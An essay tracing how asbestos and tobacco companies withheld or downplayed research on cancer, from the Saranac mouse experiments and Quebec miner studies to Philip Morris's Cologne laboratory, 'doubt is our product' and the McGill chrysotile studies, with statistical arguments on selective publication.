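Leroy Gardner, who directed the Saranac Laboratory, was the leading American researcher on how dust damages the lungs. In November 1936 nine asbestos companies, including Johns-Manville, agreed to pay about $5,000 a year for his asbestos experiments. A law firm's podcast, *Asbestos*, quotes terms under which the results would be the "property of those advancing the required funds" and would be made public only if the companies thought it desirable. Such a podcast is usually a poor source, but one sponsor later described the arrangement in nearly the same words.

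To study lung scarring and its effect on tuberculosis, Gardner's staff exposed animals to asbestos dust for hours a day. Most were guinea pigs, but some were mice that breathed long-fibred chrysotile. In 1943 Gardner told Johns-Manville that 9 of these 11 mice (81.8%) had developed tumours. None of them had asbestosis. That mattered because many doctors thought asbestos caused cancer only by scarring the lungs first, in which case preventing asbestosis would prevent the cancer too.

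Gardner published little of his asbestos work because he did not have his sponsors' permission, according to *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995). But he may not have wanted to publish the mouse results yet. In his covering letter of February 1943, according to *Asbestos*, he recommended leaving cancer out of the report he was preparing. He wanted to repeat the experiment with a proper control group and mice less prone to cancer, and he asked the National Cancer Institute for money to do it. A careful scientist could reasonably hold back a result from 11 animals for a year or two. Gardner died in 1946 without repeating the experiment, and other people then decided what to do with his findings.

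The Saranac Laboratory sent its sponsors a report in September 1948. The next month, an executive at one sponsor, Keasbey & Mattison, wrote to Vandiver Brown, the Johns-Manville attorney (*Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments*, 1948). He wrote that the report was confidential and belonged to those who had paid for it. He wanted it to cover only animals, leaving human disease for a later report. He also wanted to delete paragraph 92, headed "Neoplasm" (tumour), on the grounds that the experiments on tumours were inconclusive. He looked forward to discussing the report in the Johns-Manville boardroom on November 11.

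The mouse experiment could fairly be called inconclusive, but publishing it as an inconclusive result about cancer would have let other laboratories try the experiment themselves. Kenneth Lynch, the pathologist who had reported one of the first lung cancers in an asbestos worker, read the manuscript after Gardner's death. He recommended publishing it unchanged, although he was a consultant to another of the sponsors.

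Arthur Vorwald, Gardner's successor, published a version in 1951 with two colleagues. Schepers found that they had copied Gardner's descriptions almost word for word but left out the mouse cancers. In their June 1950 draft, they promised a complete survey of the laboratory's asbestos experiments and mentioned that the lungs of white mice had not scarred. The statement about scarring was true, but it would have reassured anyone who did not know about the tumours.

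### How sound the result was

In 1993 the epidemiologist Philip Enterline argued in a letter to a medical journal that Gardner had probably seen only adenomas, benign tumours that mice often develop without exposure to asbestos. Gerrit Schepers, a South African physician who had visited Saranac in 1949 and later ran it, replied two years later and published Gardner's handwritten notes, which a court had entrusted to him.

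Enterline was wrong that the tumours were all adenomas, but Schepers was probably also wrong to conclude that most were malignant. In his notes, Gardner described one mouse with a lung cancer that had spread to the liver and spleen, and another with tumours throughout the abdomen as well as in the lung. He put question marks after his diagnoses of two more, and thought a fifth growth might be an old abscess. The other four look like adenomas.

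Nine tumours in 11 mice was still about six times the rate that the laboratory usually saw in this kind of mouse. If the usual rate was about 14%, chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a million attempts. The main weakness was that Gardner had no mice of the same strain and age breathing clean air for comparison, and old mice of a cancer-prone strain grow many tumours. The slides also disappeared from the files around 1949, so nobody can now re-examine the tumours. His result did not settle the question, but it was strong enough that a second experiment was needed.

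In the second experiment, which followed a design Gardner had left, the laboratory exposed 179 cancer-resistant mice to chrysotile from 1951 to 1953 and kept 181 others free of it. The Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, which represented the Canadian mines, paid for the work. After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice had tumours (about 17 mice), against 5.5% of the controls (about 10), a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the time all the mice had died, the exposed animals had 5.7 times the controls' risk, according to the laboratory's statistician. Vorwald had taken the slides with him to Wayne State University, and Schepers says he urged Vorwald to publish the results. Vorwald never did so, and he served for almost thirty years as an expert for asbestos companies in lawsuits.

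This account depends heavily on one man's memory of events forty years earlier, and Schepers had not published the figures at the time either, though he did report them to the mining association. If he is right, withholding the second study was worse than withholding the first, because the second had the controls the first lacked. It also fits better than Gardner's 11 mice with Lilienfeld's charge that the industry developed evidence on cancer and then suppressed it. The mice in the second study had breathed about 5 million particles per cubic foot of air, which was the recommended limit for workers. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* argues that hiding the link with cancer delayed stricter limits, and regulators would have found a study like this one hard to ignore.

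### The Quebec miners

On his 1949 visit Schepers also found a file of human cases marked "Quebec Asbestos Workers", which held nine lung cancers and two mesotheliomas. Ivan Sabourin, the mining association's chief attorney, told Schepers that he had brought the material to Gardner in confidence between 1944 and 1946. The company doctors in Quebec, Kenneth Smith and Paul Cartier, knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 current workers, and the other 11 cases astonished them. They looked after men who still worked at the mines, while Sabourin was collecting cases among retired men.

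When Schepers returned to Saranac, Vorwald rebuked him for having mentioned the cancers in Canada. Brown then asked him to withdraw the report he had written for the South African government and, by Schepers's account, flew to South Africa to try to get it back. In *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes*, Tweedale and McCulloch also conclude that the Canadian industry suppressed evidence of these early cancers. A survey of occupational tumours published in 1952 did mention Canadian cases, so the suppression was incomplete.

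Four years later the mining association commissioned a large study of its own from the Industrial Hygiene Foundation in Pittsburgh. Braun and Walmer (1957) reported the results privately to the association in *An Epidemiological Study of Lung Cancer in Asbestos Miners*. They started with every man who was on the payroll at the towns of Asbestos or Thetford Mines in 1950 and had worked there for at least five years, and followed 5,958 of them to the end of 1955, including men who left or retired during those years. They excluded men who had retired before 1950.

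Nine of the miners certainly died of lung cancer, and three more may have. The nine deaths gave a rate of 25.5 a year per 100,000 men, compared with 22.5 in the rest of Quebec. The authors concluded that the miners had no significant excess of lung cancer.

That comparison made asbestos look safer than it should have, because the miners lived in small towns, while the provincial rate was pushed up by Montreal, where lung cancer was much more common. The authors also compared rural counties with one another and found that Megantic, the county around Thetford Mines, had nearly twice the lung cancer rate of eight counties far from the mines. They found it reassuring that Megantic's rate was still below the provincial average.

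The study was also too small and too early to reliably detect an excess of lung cancer. About two-thirds of the men were under 45, and only 30% had worked at the mines for more than 20 years, the minimum that Doll had used. At the provincial rate, about eight lung cancer deaths would have been normal. The study's own standard of significance required 14 to conclude that miners were at greater risk. *Cancer Mortality in Chinese Chrysotile Asbestos Miners* reports that a later follow-up of Quebec miners, from 1976 to 1988, found 40% more lung cancer deaths than expected. If the true excess in the 1950s had been the same, a study of this size would have detected it less than a quarter of the time.

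One result was statistically significant. Of the 181 miners who died of known causes, 32 had asbestosis on record, and 4 of those 32 died of lung cancer, compared with an expected 1.6. Braun and Walmer wrote that a miner with asbestosis seemed more likely to get cancer. But they argued that this was probably false, because company records missed many cases of asbestosis. If 20 of the men who died of other causes had also had asbestosis, the difference would no longer be significant.

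This objection is reasonable, because doctors examine the lungs of a man with lung cancer closely and so are more likely to notice scarring. But the authors assumed that every missed case was in a man without lung cancer. If just two of the five lung cancer victims with no recorded asbestosis had also had it, the link would have been significant again, even after moving the other 20.

They were much less strict about the evidence against cigarettes. They called it "most striking" that no lung cancers had occurred among the 1,265 non-smokers. With only nine proved deaths in all, this would happen by chance about one time in nine even if smoking were harmless. They were right about smoking, but they accepted weak evidence against cigarettes while explaining away somewhat stronger evidence against asbestos.

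A medical journal published the study in 1958 under the names of Braun and the statistician David Truan. Egilman, Connolly and Fehnel claim in *Exposing the "Mystery" of ABC* that the researchers had deleted all references to lung cancer. That cannot be literally true, because the published title refers to lung cancer. The published version seems to have omitted the finding about men with asbestosis but kept the reassuring comparison with the rest of Quebec. Readers therefore saw neither the one significant result that pointed to asbestos nor the researchers' doubts about it, which they could have judged for themselves.

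Withholding the two sets of results also made published evidence easier to dismiss. In 1957 Braun and Walmer dismissed the German experiment in which chrysotile had given mice lung cancer, partly because no other investigator had duplicated it. No duplication had been published, but if Schepers is right, the association that received their report already had the results of the 1951–53 mouse study, which it had paid for. In their foreword, they thank Smith and Sabourin, both of whom had heard about Gardner's mice from Schepers, but Braun and Walmer may well not have known about the unpublished results. The association privately came to accept that chrysotile was "in the same boat" as the other kinds of asbestos, according to minutes that Tweedale and McCulloch quote.

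An author can also withhold a finding by citing only part of someone else's work. In 1972, McGill University researchers funded by the mining association cited a geological thesis on the Quebec mines. Egilman and colleagues say the researchers reported the actinolite described in the thesis but not its twelve pages on crocidolite in the ore. That finding would have been awkward for an industry that blamed mesothelioma on crocidolite and sold its chrysotile as pure. Egilman has often testified for asbestos victims, and any author citing a thesis leaves most of it out, so the omission is weaker evidence of withholding than a deleted paragraph and a letter asking for the deletion.

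### Philip Morris's laboratory in Cologne

In the early 1970s Philip Morris acquired a German research laboratory, the Institut für Industrielle und Biologische Forschung (INBIFO), and took steps to hide how its findings reached the company. In *The Whole Truth and Nothing but the Truth?* (2005), Pascal Diethelm, Jean-Charles Rielle and Martin McKee reconstructed the arrangement from company papers. A Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, acted as coordinator and passed the findings on to the United States, so that it would be hard to connect the experiments with Philip Morris. Many people inside the company did not know about the arrangement. Its research director, Thomas Osdene, left handwritten instructions to ship documents to Cologne and to send important letters to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them.

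INBIFO's most important unpublished work concerned sidestream smoke, which drifts off the end of a cigarette between puffs and makes up most second-hand smoke. Suzaynn Schick and Stanton Glantz analysed the laboratory's reports from the 1980s in *Philip Morris Toxicological Experiments with Fresh Sidestream Smoke*, published in 2005. They found that, gram for gram, inhaled sidestream smoke was about four times as toxic to the test animals as the smoke that smokers draw in. Tar from sidestream smoke was two to six times as potent in causing skin tumours in mice.

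These experiments made Hirayama's finding more plausible while the companies were advertising that it contained a statistical error. They did not prove that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in people, because a bystander breathes far less smoke than a smoker. But a regulator who had known about the experiments in the 1980s would have had less reason to wait for more evidence.

INBIFO did publish some of its research. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* (MacKenzie and Collin, 2008) reports that Roger Walk, a former research director there, offered a 1992 scientific congress in Bangkok a poster of INBIFO data that he or his colleagues had already presented in Germany. The next year, Walk wrote that his main contact at the Thai institute he was advising knew of INBIFO's link to Philip Morris, but that the other scientists probably did not. Diethelm and his colleagues found that INBIFO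 published only a small part of its research, that this part differed considerably from the unpublished work, and that much of it suited the industry. Presenting posters makes a laboratory look open, so people are less likely to ask about its other reports.

### What a few honest studies can do

Selective publication can hide strong evidence of harm even if every published study is sound. Suppose that a product is harmful, that a competent study has an 80% chance of detecting the harm, and that the sponsor publishes only the studies that find none. Out of 20 competent studies, about 16 will find harm, and readers will see only the other 4.

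A reader knows that a study finds nothing 95% of the time when a product is harmless and 20% of the time when it is harmful. Each published study is therefore 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, times as likely if the product is safe. Under Bayes's rule, if the studies are independent, she multiplies the odds that it is safe by 4.75 for each one:

(0.95 / 0.2)⁴ ≈ 509

Someone who had been 99% sure that the product was harmful would end up thinking it about five times as likely to be safe as harmful. Her only mistake would be believing she had seen all the evidence. Each of the 16 missing results is 16 times as likely if the product is harmful as if it is safe (0.80/0.05), so all 20 studies together would have made the harm virtually certain.

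Withholding bad results stops working if even a few of them leak. If one of the 16 leaks, the odds in favour of safety fall from about 509 to 1 to about 32 to 1. A second leak brings them down to 2 to 1, and after a third the reader should think harm eight times as likely as safety. A sponsor that withholds only half of its bad results therefore gains very little. This may be why the companies reacted so strongly when a visiting student talked about the mouse experiments.

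The figure of 509 is also too high for four real studies, because real studies share weaknesses. If all four had followed workers for only eight years, they would all have missed the cancers for the same reason, and together they would deserve hardly more weight than one. A study's weight also depends on its power. The 1957 study of Quebec miners had roughly a 23% chance of detecting a 40% excess of lung cancer, so its failure to find one should have multiplied the odds against such an excess by only 0.95/0.77, or about 1.2. The study was large for its time, and a reader who knew only that it covered nearly 6,000 men would probably have given it much more weight.

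### Why small studies are easier to exploit

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner, 2020) presents a computer model of this kind of persuasion. It is related to the model of industrial selection, but here the company tries to influence the people who listen to scientists rather than the scientists themselves.

As in that model, the scientists test whichever of two options they think better and share their results. Here the familiar option works half the time and the new one slightly more often. Policymakers run no tests and learn from the scientists they know and from a propagandist, who also runs genuine experiments on the new option but shares only the results in which it did badly. In many runs, the scientists correctly settled on the new option while the policymakers became confident that the familiar one was better, even though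 nobody had invented any data.

The propagandist depends on unlucky results, and small studies produce more of them. Suppose the new option works 55% of the time and the propagandist can afford to test it on 1,000 patients. A study is misleading if the option works in fewer than half of its patients.

| How the propagandist divides the patients | Chance that a study misleads | Misleading studies to publish |
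|---|---|---|
| 100 studies of 10 patients | 26% | About 26 |
| 10 studies of 100 patients | 13% | About 1 |
| 1 study of 1,000 patients | Under 0.1% | Almost certainly none |

A sensible reader gives little weight to one study of 10 patients. She gives more weight to 26 such studies that all had similar results, but she never sees the other 74 studies.

Weatherall and his colleagues also found that a propagandist can mislead people without running any experiments, by circulating independent scientists' results that happen to point the wrong way. This works best when many scientists publish small studies. Tobacco companies did something similar when they mailed American doctors a free newsletter of research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Nobody withheld the other studies, which were in the library, but few doctors had time to look them up.

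In the basic model, policymakers trust the propagandist as much as an honest scientist, however many misleading results in a row he brings them. Real officials sometimes get suspicious, but the practical lesson still seems right: public money does more good in one large trial than in thirty small ones. But if the sponsor can veto publication of the large trial, it has to suppress only one result to leave readers with no findings.

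### When silence should count as bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that a seller's silence should reveal a bad product. Suppose a product's safety is scored from 0 to 100, and the seller knows the score and can choose to prove it to buyers. Buyers who hear nothing might guess 50. Sellers who score above 50 would then show their results, so buyers would lower their guess for a silent seller to 25. That gives sellers between 25 and 50 a reason to show theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller stays silent and buyers can infer his score.

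If it worked in practice, selective publication would be pointless. It needs several conditions, and the asbestos and tobacco companies escaped most of them.

Buyers can treat a seller's silence as a sign of bad results only if they know the seller has results. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that if some sellers have never tested their product, those with bad results can hide among them. If buyers know that half of all sellers have no results, they will rate a silent one at about 41 out of 100, and any seller with a lower score does better by keeping quiet. Even if 90% of sellers have tested, buyers will rate a silent one at about 24. Workers who handled asbestos did not know that anyone had exposed mice to it, and nobody could ask Philip Morris for results from a laboratory they did not know it owned. People who want to see technology companies' unpublished research have the same difficulty.

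Readers also have to notice a silence before they can draw conclusions from it. The 1951 Saranac paper looked like a full account, so readers had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. The argument further assumes that a seller can stay quiet but cannot lie. The cigarette companies denied the danger from 1954 on, and for decades the denials did them very little harm.

A company with a good product may still keep its tests secret because competitors could learn from them or because lawyers could quote an awkward sentence in court. The more common such reasons are among honest companies, the less anyone can infer from silence. Buyers may also fail to draw the inference when it is justified. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory disclosure game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players who received no information did not assume the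 worst nearly as much as they should have, and players who held bad information profited by withholding it.

Medical journals have partly corrected the first of these conditions. Since 2005 the leading journals have refused to publish clinical trials unless the researchers registered them in advance, so anyone can now see if a company ran five trials and published only two. Nothing comparable existed for animal experiments on asbestos or cigarette smoke.

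Registration does not help when nobody has looked for the harm. If buyers punish a seller for hiding bad results, a seller who expects bad results may prefer not to test. Owens-Illinois, a glass company, had Saranac test Kaylo, its pipe insulation, which was about 15% asbestos. According to Schepers, who published the results in 1955, the company wanted to know how soon the dust would begin to affect the lungs. The laboratory therefore killed animals every three months, and very few lived to the age at which cancers usually appear. He does not suggest that anyone chose the design to avoid finding cancer. But if a customer had asked whether the tests had shown that Kaylo caused cancer, Owens-Illinois could have honestly answered no.

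## Claims that the harm was not proven

A company that withholds bad results, or never looks for them, can truthfully say that nobody has published proof of harm. The cigarette companies kept saying this long after independent scientists had published such proof. They argued that statistics cannot show cause, that nobody knew how smoke could cause cancer, and that lung cancer has other causes. They concluded that there was no reason to act. A careful scientist could have accepted all three premises in 1950, but even then the conclusion did not follow from them.

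### Statistics and cause

The case-control studies of 1950 had real weaknesses because they relied on sick people's memories of how much they had smoked, and on hospital patients, who may differ from everyone else. The remedy was to ask healthy people about their smoking and wait to see who died. Doll and Hill did this with about 40,000 British doctors, and Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn with about 188,000 American men. In mid-1954 both teams reported that smokers were dying of lung cancer at a much higher rate than nonsmokers. The Frank Statement had claimed that January that there was no proof, and within about six months these results made that claim much harder to defend.

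Some other factor could still have caused people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a paid adviser to British tobacco manufacturers, suggested in the late 1950s that this factor might be a gene. SourceWatch's *Smokers cause their own cancer* describes a British American Tobacco document in which the British industry's research council considered a similar idea.

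In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out how common such a gene would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry it, smokers will have R times the risk of non-smokers, where

R = (1 + p₁(r − 1)) / (1 + p₀(r − 1))

Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For a gene alone to explain this, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, however much it raised the risk. If it raised the risk thirtyfold and 5% of non-smokers carried it, about 73% of smokers would need to carry it. Nobody had found such a gene. A gene also could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common within two generations, or why the risk fell in people who gave up smoking.

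In 1964 the Surgeon General's committee agreed with the companies' premise that statistics alone cannot prove cause, and called causation a matter of judgement. It considered whether the association was strong, whether different studies agreed, whether smoking came before the disease, and whether the biology fitted. The companies kept repeating the premise as if there were no evidence besides the statistics.

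The date when doubt became unreasonable is disputed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) argued that science had established the link between smoking and lung cancer by the early 1950s, whereas Kessler dated the consensus to 1964. Both could be right, since evidence can be sufficient some years before most scientists accept it. For lung cancer, the late 1950s seem a fair date.

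### Mechanism and other causes

In 1950 nobody knew how smoke might cause cancer. The mouse experiments of 1953 made a direct effect of tar plausible, and chemists found known carcinogens in smoke during the same decade. But it took until 1996 for researchers to show that a chemical formed from tar damages p53, a tumour-suppressing gene, at the same points where smokers' lung tumours often carry mutations.

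For decades, tobacco and asbestos companies could truthfully say that how their products caused disease was not fully understood, but that was never a good reason to dismiss the other evidence. John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a London water pump in 1854, about thirty years before Robert Koch identified the bacterium, and people who stopped drinking the water were safer whether or not they knew why.

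Lung cancer also had other causes in 1950, in 1964 and ever since, but a second cause does not make the first one less harmful. In 1979 Hammond, Selikoff and Herbert Seidman compared lung cancer death rates by smoking and asbestos work:

| | Did not work with asbestos | Worked with asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 11 | 58 |
| Smoked | 123 | 602 |

*Lung cancer deaths a year per 100,000 men.*

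Among men who smoked and were also exposed to asbestos, not smoking would have prevented about 90% of the deaths, and avoiding asbestos about 80%. The figures add up to more than 100% because many of these men would have lived if they had avoided either one. Cigarette and asbestos manufacturers could each truthfully blame the other's product, but this did not reduce the number of deaths their own had caused.

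### From "not proven" to "do nothing"

The amount of evidence needed to justify an action depends on the action's drawbacks. Suppose a warning label has drawbacks equal to 1 unit of harm and would prevent 100 units if cigarettes are dangerous. The label is worth having if the chance that they are dangerous exceeds 1%. A ban that prevents the same harm but has drawbacks equal to 60 units is worth having only if that chance exceeds 60%.

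In a 1965 lecture, Bradford Hill said he would restrict a drug for morning sickness on fairly slight evidence, but would want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes they enjoyed. He added that this did not mean answering every critic before acting. A demand for strong proof can therefore be honest when the proposed measure is drastic. But the companies also used "not proven" to argue against warnings and against any smoker's private decision to quit. By 1950 the evidence was already good enough for a doctor to mention it to a patient.

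SourceWatch's *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem* quotes a 1962 paper in which Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, asked whether a company that pleaded "not proven" could justify withholding its own data on smoke because publication might hurt it financially. Such a company would help cause the lack of evidence it complained about.

### Doubt as a product

By the late 1960s the public had begun to accept the evidence. *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025), a collection of the industry's remarks, includes a report that cigarette makers faced more than 13 restrictive bills in Congress. It also quotes a distributor who complained that people believed the health agencies' "wild statistical claims".

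In 1969 Brown & Williamson considered printing arguments about smoking and health in its cigarette advertisements. Its staff wrote in a planning paper that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and establish a controversy. SourceWatch, which quotes the paper in *Smoking and Health Proposal*, guesses that a marketing supervisor, Robert Pittman, wrote it with colleagues after a vice president, John Burgard, ordered the project. The company drafted such advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups.

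The memo, which many people read as a confession, is better evidence of method than of what its writers knew. They also wrote that a controversy would give them an opening to present "the real facts", and a list of objectives filed beside the memo calls the link with lung cancer a "false conviction". They were marketing staff and may have believed this. Their method did not require persuading anyone that cigarettes were safe, since smokers who thought the experts disagreed could carry on smoking.

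In May 1972 Fred Panzer, who handled public relations at the Tobacco Institute, described the same method to its president. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a holding strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to SourceWatch. The strategy included calling for more research as the only way to settle the question. In fact, the industry had also denied the charge many times.

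S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco and sat on its board, later criticised the approach in a 1976 essay on smoking and causation. According to Glantz's summary in *What the BAT chief scientist had to say about causality* (2026), Green observed that the industry had manipulated the debate so well that scientists and lawyers had become obsessed with causality.

Newspapers and magazines helped to keep the controversy going. *Print media coverage of research on passive smoking* (Kennedy and Bero, 1999) examined 272 American articles from 1981 to 1994 that reported research on second-hand smoke, 180 from five large newspapers and 92 from magazines, excluding opinion pieces. Two readers judged each article separately, and 168 articles (62%) left the impression that the research was controversial. This proportion did not fall over time, even though the major scientific reviews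 of 1986 and 1992 both concluded that second-hand smoke was harmful.

Still, 94% of the newspaper articles and 79% of the magazine articles described second-hand smoke as a hazard. At least half of all the articles must therefore have left the impression that the smoke was harmful and also that the harm was in doubt. Panzer had described roughly this outcome, in which the charge was doubted but not successfully denied.

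The industry achieved this with very little research. Only 15 of the 121 studies that the journalists cited came from projects or publications it had sponsored. But 52% of the newspaper articles quoted a tobacco representative, almost as many as quoted a health official (56%), probably because reporters were in the habit of giving both sides. Magazines that accepted tobacco advertising were also more likely to call the research controversial, although Kennedy and Bero could not show that the advertising was the reason. Health magazines, for example, may refuse such advertisements and also employ better-informed writers.

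### A test for a shifting standard

Honest doubters and paid ones often say the same things. To tell them apart, it helps to check whether they say in advance what evidence would be enough, and whether they demand more once someone provides it. Someone who doubts a harm because nobody has produced it in animals should become more worried when somebody does. If the new result makes no difference and they ask for other evidence, the lack of animal evidence was probably not the reason for their doubt.

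In the Frank Statement, the cigarette companies promised research but did not say what finding would settle whether smoking caused lung cancer. They dismissed human studies as mere statistics and experiments on mice as irrelevant to people. In 1970 Oscar Auerbach and Hammond reported lung tumours in beagles that had inhaled cigarette smoke through tubes in their windpipes, and the Tobacco Institute disputed the finding. Some of its criticisms may have been fair, but by then researchers had completed large prospective studies, produced tumours in animals and identified carcinogens in smoke, and the companies still said the harm was not proven.

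A speaker can also pass the test by naming evidence that nobody could collect. In one magazine article in Kennedy and Bero's sample, the writer rejected the EPA's assessment of second-hand smoke because none of the studies was a "'high validity' randomized prospective study". Such a study would mean randomly assigning people to breathe smoke for decades. The magazine did not mention the writer's ties to the tobacco industry. The test should therefore count only evidence that researchers could feasibly and ethically collect.

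Scientists sometimes have good reason to demand stronger evidence, for instance when a new study has the same flaw as the old ones. Regulators can also loosen the standard. For its 1992 assessment, the EPA used a 90% confidence interval instead of the usual 95%, and the industry was entitled to object. A federal judge set the assessment aside in 1998 on procedural grounds, without finding that the science was invalid, and a higher court later threw out his ruling. A single change of standard is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, but a series of changes that always protects the same conclusion is fairly strong evidence.

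### Hans Selye and research on stress

Distraction research adds to the list of other causes, which makes the premise about them more persuasive. The cigarette companies were particularly interested in stress. Hans Selye, a Montreal endocrinologist, described the body's response to stress in 1936 and became one of the world's best-known medical scientists.

According to VICE's *The 'Father of Stress' Was a Tobacco Industry Shill* (2017), Selye asked the American Tobacco Company for money in 1958 and it turned him down. The next year, a lawyer defending cigarette makers recruited him to help argue that a correlation between smoking and cancer did not show that smoking caused cancer. In 1966, industry lawyers paid him $2,000 for a report. According to their memo, quoted in The Rheumatologist, he was willing to write for them and wanted "a suggested guideline". The lawyers proposed that he comment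 on "the unlikelihood of there being a mechanism" by which smoking could cause heart disease. They also suggested saying that even if smoking caused some cancers, other influences accounted for most of the deaths.

In 1969 Hans Selye told a committee of the Canadian Parliament that anti-smoking campaigns often did more damage by creating hypochondriacs. The Council for Tobacco Research later gave him $50,000 a year for three years as a special project. *The "father of stress" meets "big tobacco"* (Petticrew and Lee, 2011) found that tobacco companies used his research in court to argue that smoking did not cause heart disease or cancer. Petticrew said in a story carried by WRVO (2014) that the industry had vetted the content and agreed the wording of Selye's papers.

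Selye's laboratory work on stress was ordinary distraction research. The science was real, and stress may well contribute to heart disease. The reports that lawyers helped to plan were worse, because readers took them for a scientist's independent opinion. He may still have believed what he wrote. He seems to have believed that smoking relieved stress, while the companies preferred the claim that stress itself caused cancer. The companies seem to have cared more about having an explanation available than about which one it was. When other researchers lost interest in Selye's theory in the 1970s, the companies shifted their funding to work on "Type A" personalities, people who are always hurried and easily angered.

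Distraction research is hard to identify from a single grant, because public agencies also need to study stress, genes and damp housing. The sponsor's whole list of projects is more informative, because a company that wants to know why people get heart disease would also study its own product as a possible cause.

### The McGill studies

The defence of chrysotile is much harder to judge, because part of it is true. By the mid-1960s the Quebec mining companies could no longer plausibly deny that asbestos caused cancer, but they could argue that chrysotile, the fibre they sold, was not the cause. J. Corbett McDonald, an epidemiologist at McGill University, began studying chrysotile workers then with support from the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, according to ICIJ's *Exporting an Epidemic*. His group followed about 11,000 men born between 1891 and 1920 who had worked in the mines and mills.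 The study became one of the largest and most influential of asbestos workers.

The McGill researchers and others proposed a succession of contaminants that might explain the cancers. Egilman, Fehnel and Bohme (2003), in *Exposing the "myth" of ABC, 'anything But Chrysotile'*, called these explanations myths. An earlier draft by Egilman and colleagues sets out the sequence:

1. In the 1960s, researchers suspected oils that got into the asbestos from the ore, the machinery or the plastic bags. In 1969 Wagner and Berry removed the oils and found that the fibres caused at least as many mesotheliomas in rats.
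2. In the late 1970s, McDonald's group blamed crocidolite, which a gas-mask factory near one mine was said to have used from 1939 to 1941. Later researchers checked the job histories of 20 miners with mesothelioma and found that none had worked on the masks.
3. From the 1990s, the group put most of the blame on tremolite, an amphibole that occurs naturally in some Quebec ore.

The McDonalds reported tremolite measurements from the lungs of 83 dead miners. Concentrations were more than four times as high in the 58 men from the central mines at Thetford as in the 25 from outlying mines, and almost all the mesotheliomas were in men who had worked at the central mines. Egilman and his co-authors replied that the study the McDonalds cited did not contain this comparison, and the study's lead author confirmed this. No publication named the mines in each group, so nobody else could check the result.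 The McDonalds themselves had noted that most of the outlying mines had opened too recently for mesotheliomas to appear.

The objection about the unnamed mines seems the strongest, and it does not depend on anyone's motives. *McGill asbestos study flawed, epidemiologist says* (Shochat and Loiero, 2012) reports that John Dement and Richard Lemen, two other asbestos specialists, also asked to see the data. After complaints from Egilman, McGill's research integrity officer, Abraham Fuks, reviewed the matter in 2012 and wrote that he found no support for the allegations. Schachtman, a lawyer who sides with asbestos defendants, treats this as decisive in *Egilman's Allegations Against McDonald and His Epidemiologic Research Are Baseless*. Egilman answered in *McGill's dismissal of complaints alleging improprieties in its asbestos industry funded research* that Fuks had not addressed the main allegations,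 and pointed out that Fuks had been dean of medicine when the first complaint arrived in 2002. McGill was not an ideal judge of its own professor, but nobody has shown that McDonald invented data.

The test of a shifting standard gives a mixed result here. Dropping the oil theory after an experiment refuted it was good science, and tremolite was a reasonable thing to look for next. But the mining industry kept the same conclusion through all three explanations. The last explanation did little to help the industry, because commercial chrysotile contained tremolite, which Doll and Julian Peto pointed out in 1985 made the question mostly academic. A builder who sawed an asbestos-cement sheet inhaled any tremolite in it along with the chrysotile.

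### Why "less potent" does not mean "safe"

There is good evidence that amphiboles are more potent causes of mesothelioma than chrysotile. Chrysotile fibres break up and leave the lungs fairly quickly, while amphibole fibres can remain for decades. Groups of workers exposed mainly to crocidolite, an amphibole, have also had far more mesotheliomas than groups exposed mainly to chrysotile. *Fiber Follies* (Schachtman, 2026) cites a 2000 review that put the risk from crocidolite at about 500 times that from chrysotile, and a 2018 review that gave ratios of 1 to 83 to 376 for chrysotile, amosite and crocidolite.

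Baur and Frank (2021) dispute figures like these in *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests*. They argue that the reviews misclassified workers' exposure, that chrysotile can start a cancer before it leaves the lungs, and that in some animal experiments it caused as many tumours as crocidolite. They concede that some scientists regard the difference in risk as a legitimate open question. Old dust measurements are poor, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But the errors would have to be enormous and mostly in one direction to remove a difference of a hundredfold or more.

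A panel convened by Health Canada came to a similar view. CMAJ (2008) reported that its members agreed chrysotile was less carcinogenic than amphiboles for mesothelioma but did cause lung cancer. One member, Bice Fubini, said chrysotile "has to be banned". The Canadian government delayed releasing the report, and another member said the report would not have helped Canada's position in treaty talks on hazardous exports. CMAJ noted that the panel also relied on reviews that found less disease than expected among Quebec miners and more than expected among textile workers in South Carolina. Both groups worked mainly with chrysotile, so the risk must depend on more than the type of fibre, probably including its length and how workers handle it.

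Relative potency does not measure how dangerous the weaker fibre is. In McDonald's own study, 38 of the 8,009 men who had died by the end of 1992 had died of mesothelioma, a disease that would normally cause about one death in that number. The industry had funded much of the evidence that its product, as sold, was harmful.

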